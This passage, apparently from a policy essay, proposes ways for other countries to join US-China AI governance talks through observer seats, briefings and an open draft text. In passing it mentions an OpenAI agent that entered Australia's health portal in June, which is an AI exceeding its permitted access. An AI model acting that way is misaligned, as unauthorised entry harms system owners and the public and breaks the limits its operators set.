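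The expert group also had to consult regional organisations and hold two meetings with all UN members, so outsiders heard about its work before it finished. But both tracks were UN processes, and the norms already existed when the split began. The US and China have no duty to consult anyone about their AI dialogue, and they have yet to agree on basic definitions. A Chinese commentary, Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* (2026), describes regional cooperation and talks between major powers as complementary, but does not propose a place for other countries in the talks.

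The exchange could work as follows. The numbers are only suggestions, and as of early December 2026 neither power had publicly offered any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the two powers provide | What other countries provide | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer seats | Four places at technical sessions on definitions and report forms | One expert each from Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America | Military subjects and live incidents |
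| Briefings after each round | A written note within 14 days and a meeting open to all governments | Questions, and incidents from their own networks | Company secrets and unpatched security holes |
| Open text | A published draft, 60 days for comments, then a version that any state can join | Proposed changes, collected in one document | Nothing in the text itself |

Observers could speak but could not block an agreement. Each region would choose its own expert for a two-year term, so the two powers could not invite only experts friendly to them. The experts would report back to governments in their region and could point out early if a reporting form required staff or equipment that most countries lacked.

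A briefing would need to state which definitions the two sides had agreed on, which they still disputed and what they would discuss next. If they could not agree on a joint note, each could publish its own, as they did in September. Briefings need not prevent confidential bargaining, since American negotiators regularly briefed NATO allies during the missile talks of the 1980s. Briefings would be useful only if other governments received them while the text could still change.

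The open text matters most because other countries could propose corrections to it. Suppose the first draft defined an incident as an AI system entering computers in China or the United States without permission. Australia, whose health portal an OpenAI agent entered in June, could propose replacing the two names with "any participating country". The two powers would have to answer that proposal in writing before they signed. Once the text was finished, any country could join it without the founders' approval.

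Beijing would find it awkward to refuse, since Chinese officials say they want more countries to have a voice. Washington might object if the UN ran the process, but the two powers could give the first briefing at a G20 meeting or the 2027 Geneva AI summit. Both would have to accept slower drafting and some risk of leaks. In return, they would learn which clauses other countries would reject before spending months negotiating them.

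If the two powers refused, other governments could still publish a draft definition and start using it to warn each other. The Tribune advises India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle what they mean. A draft backed by India, the EU and several African and Latin American countries would be hard to dismiss as one bloc's demand, and its supporters could present it at the UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027.
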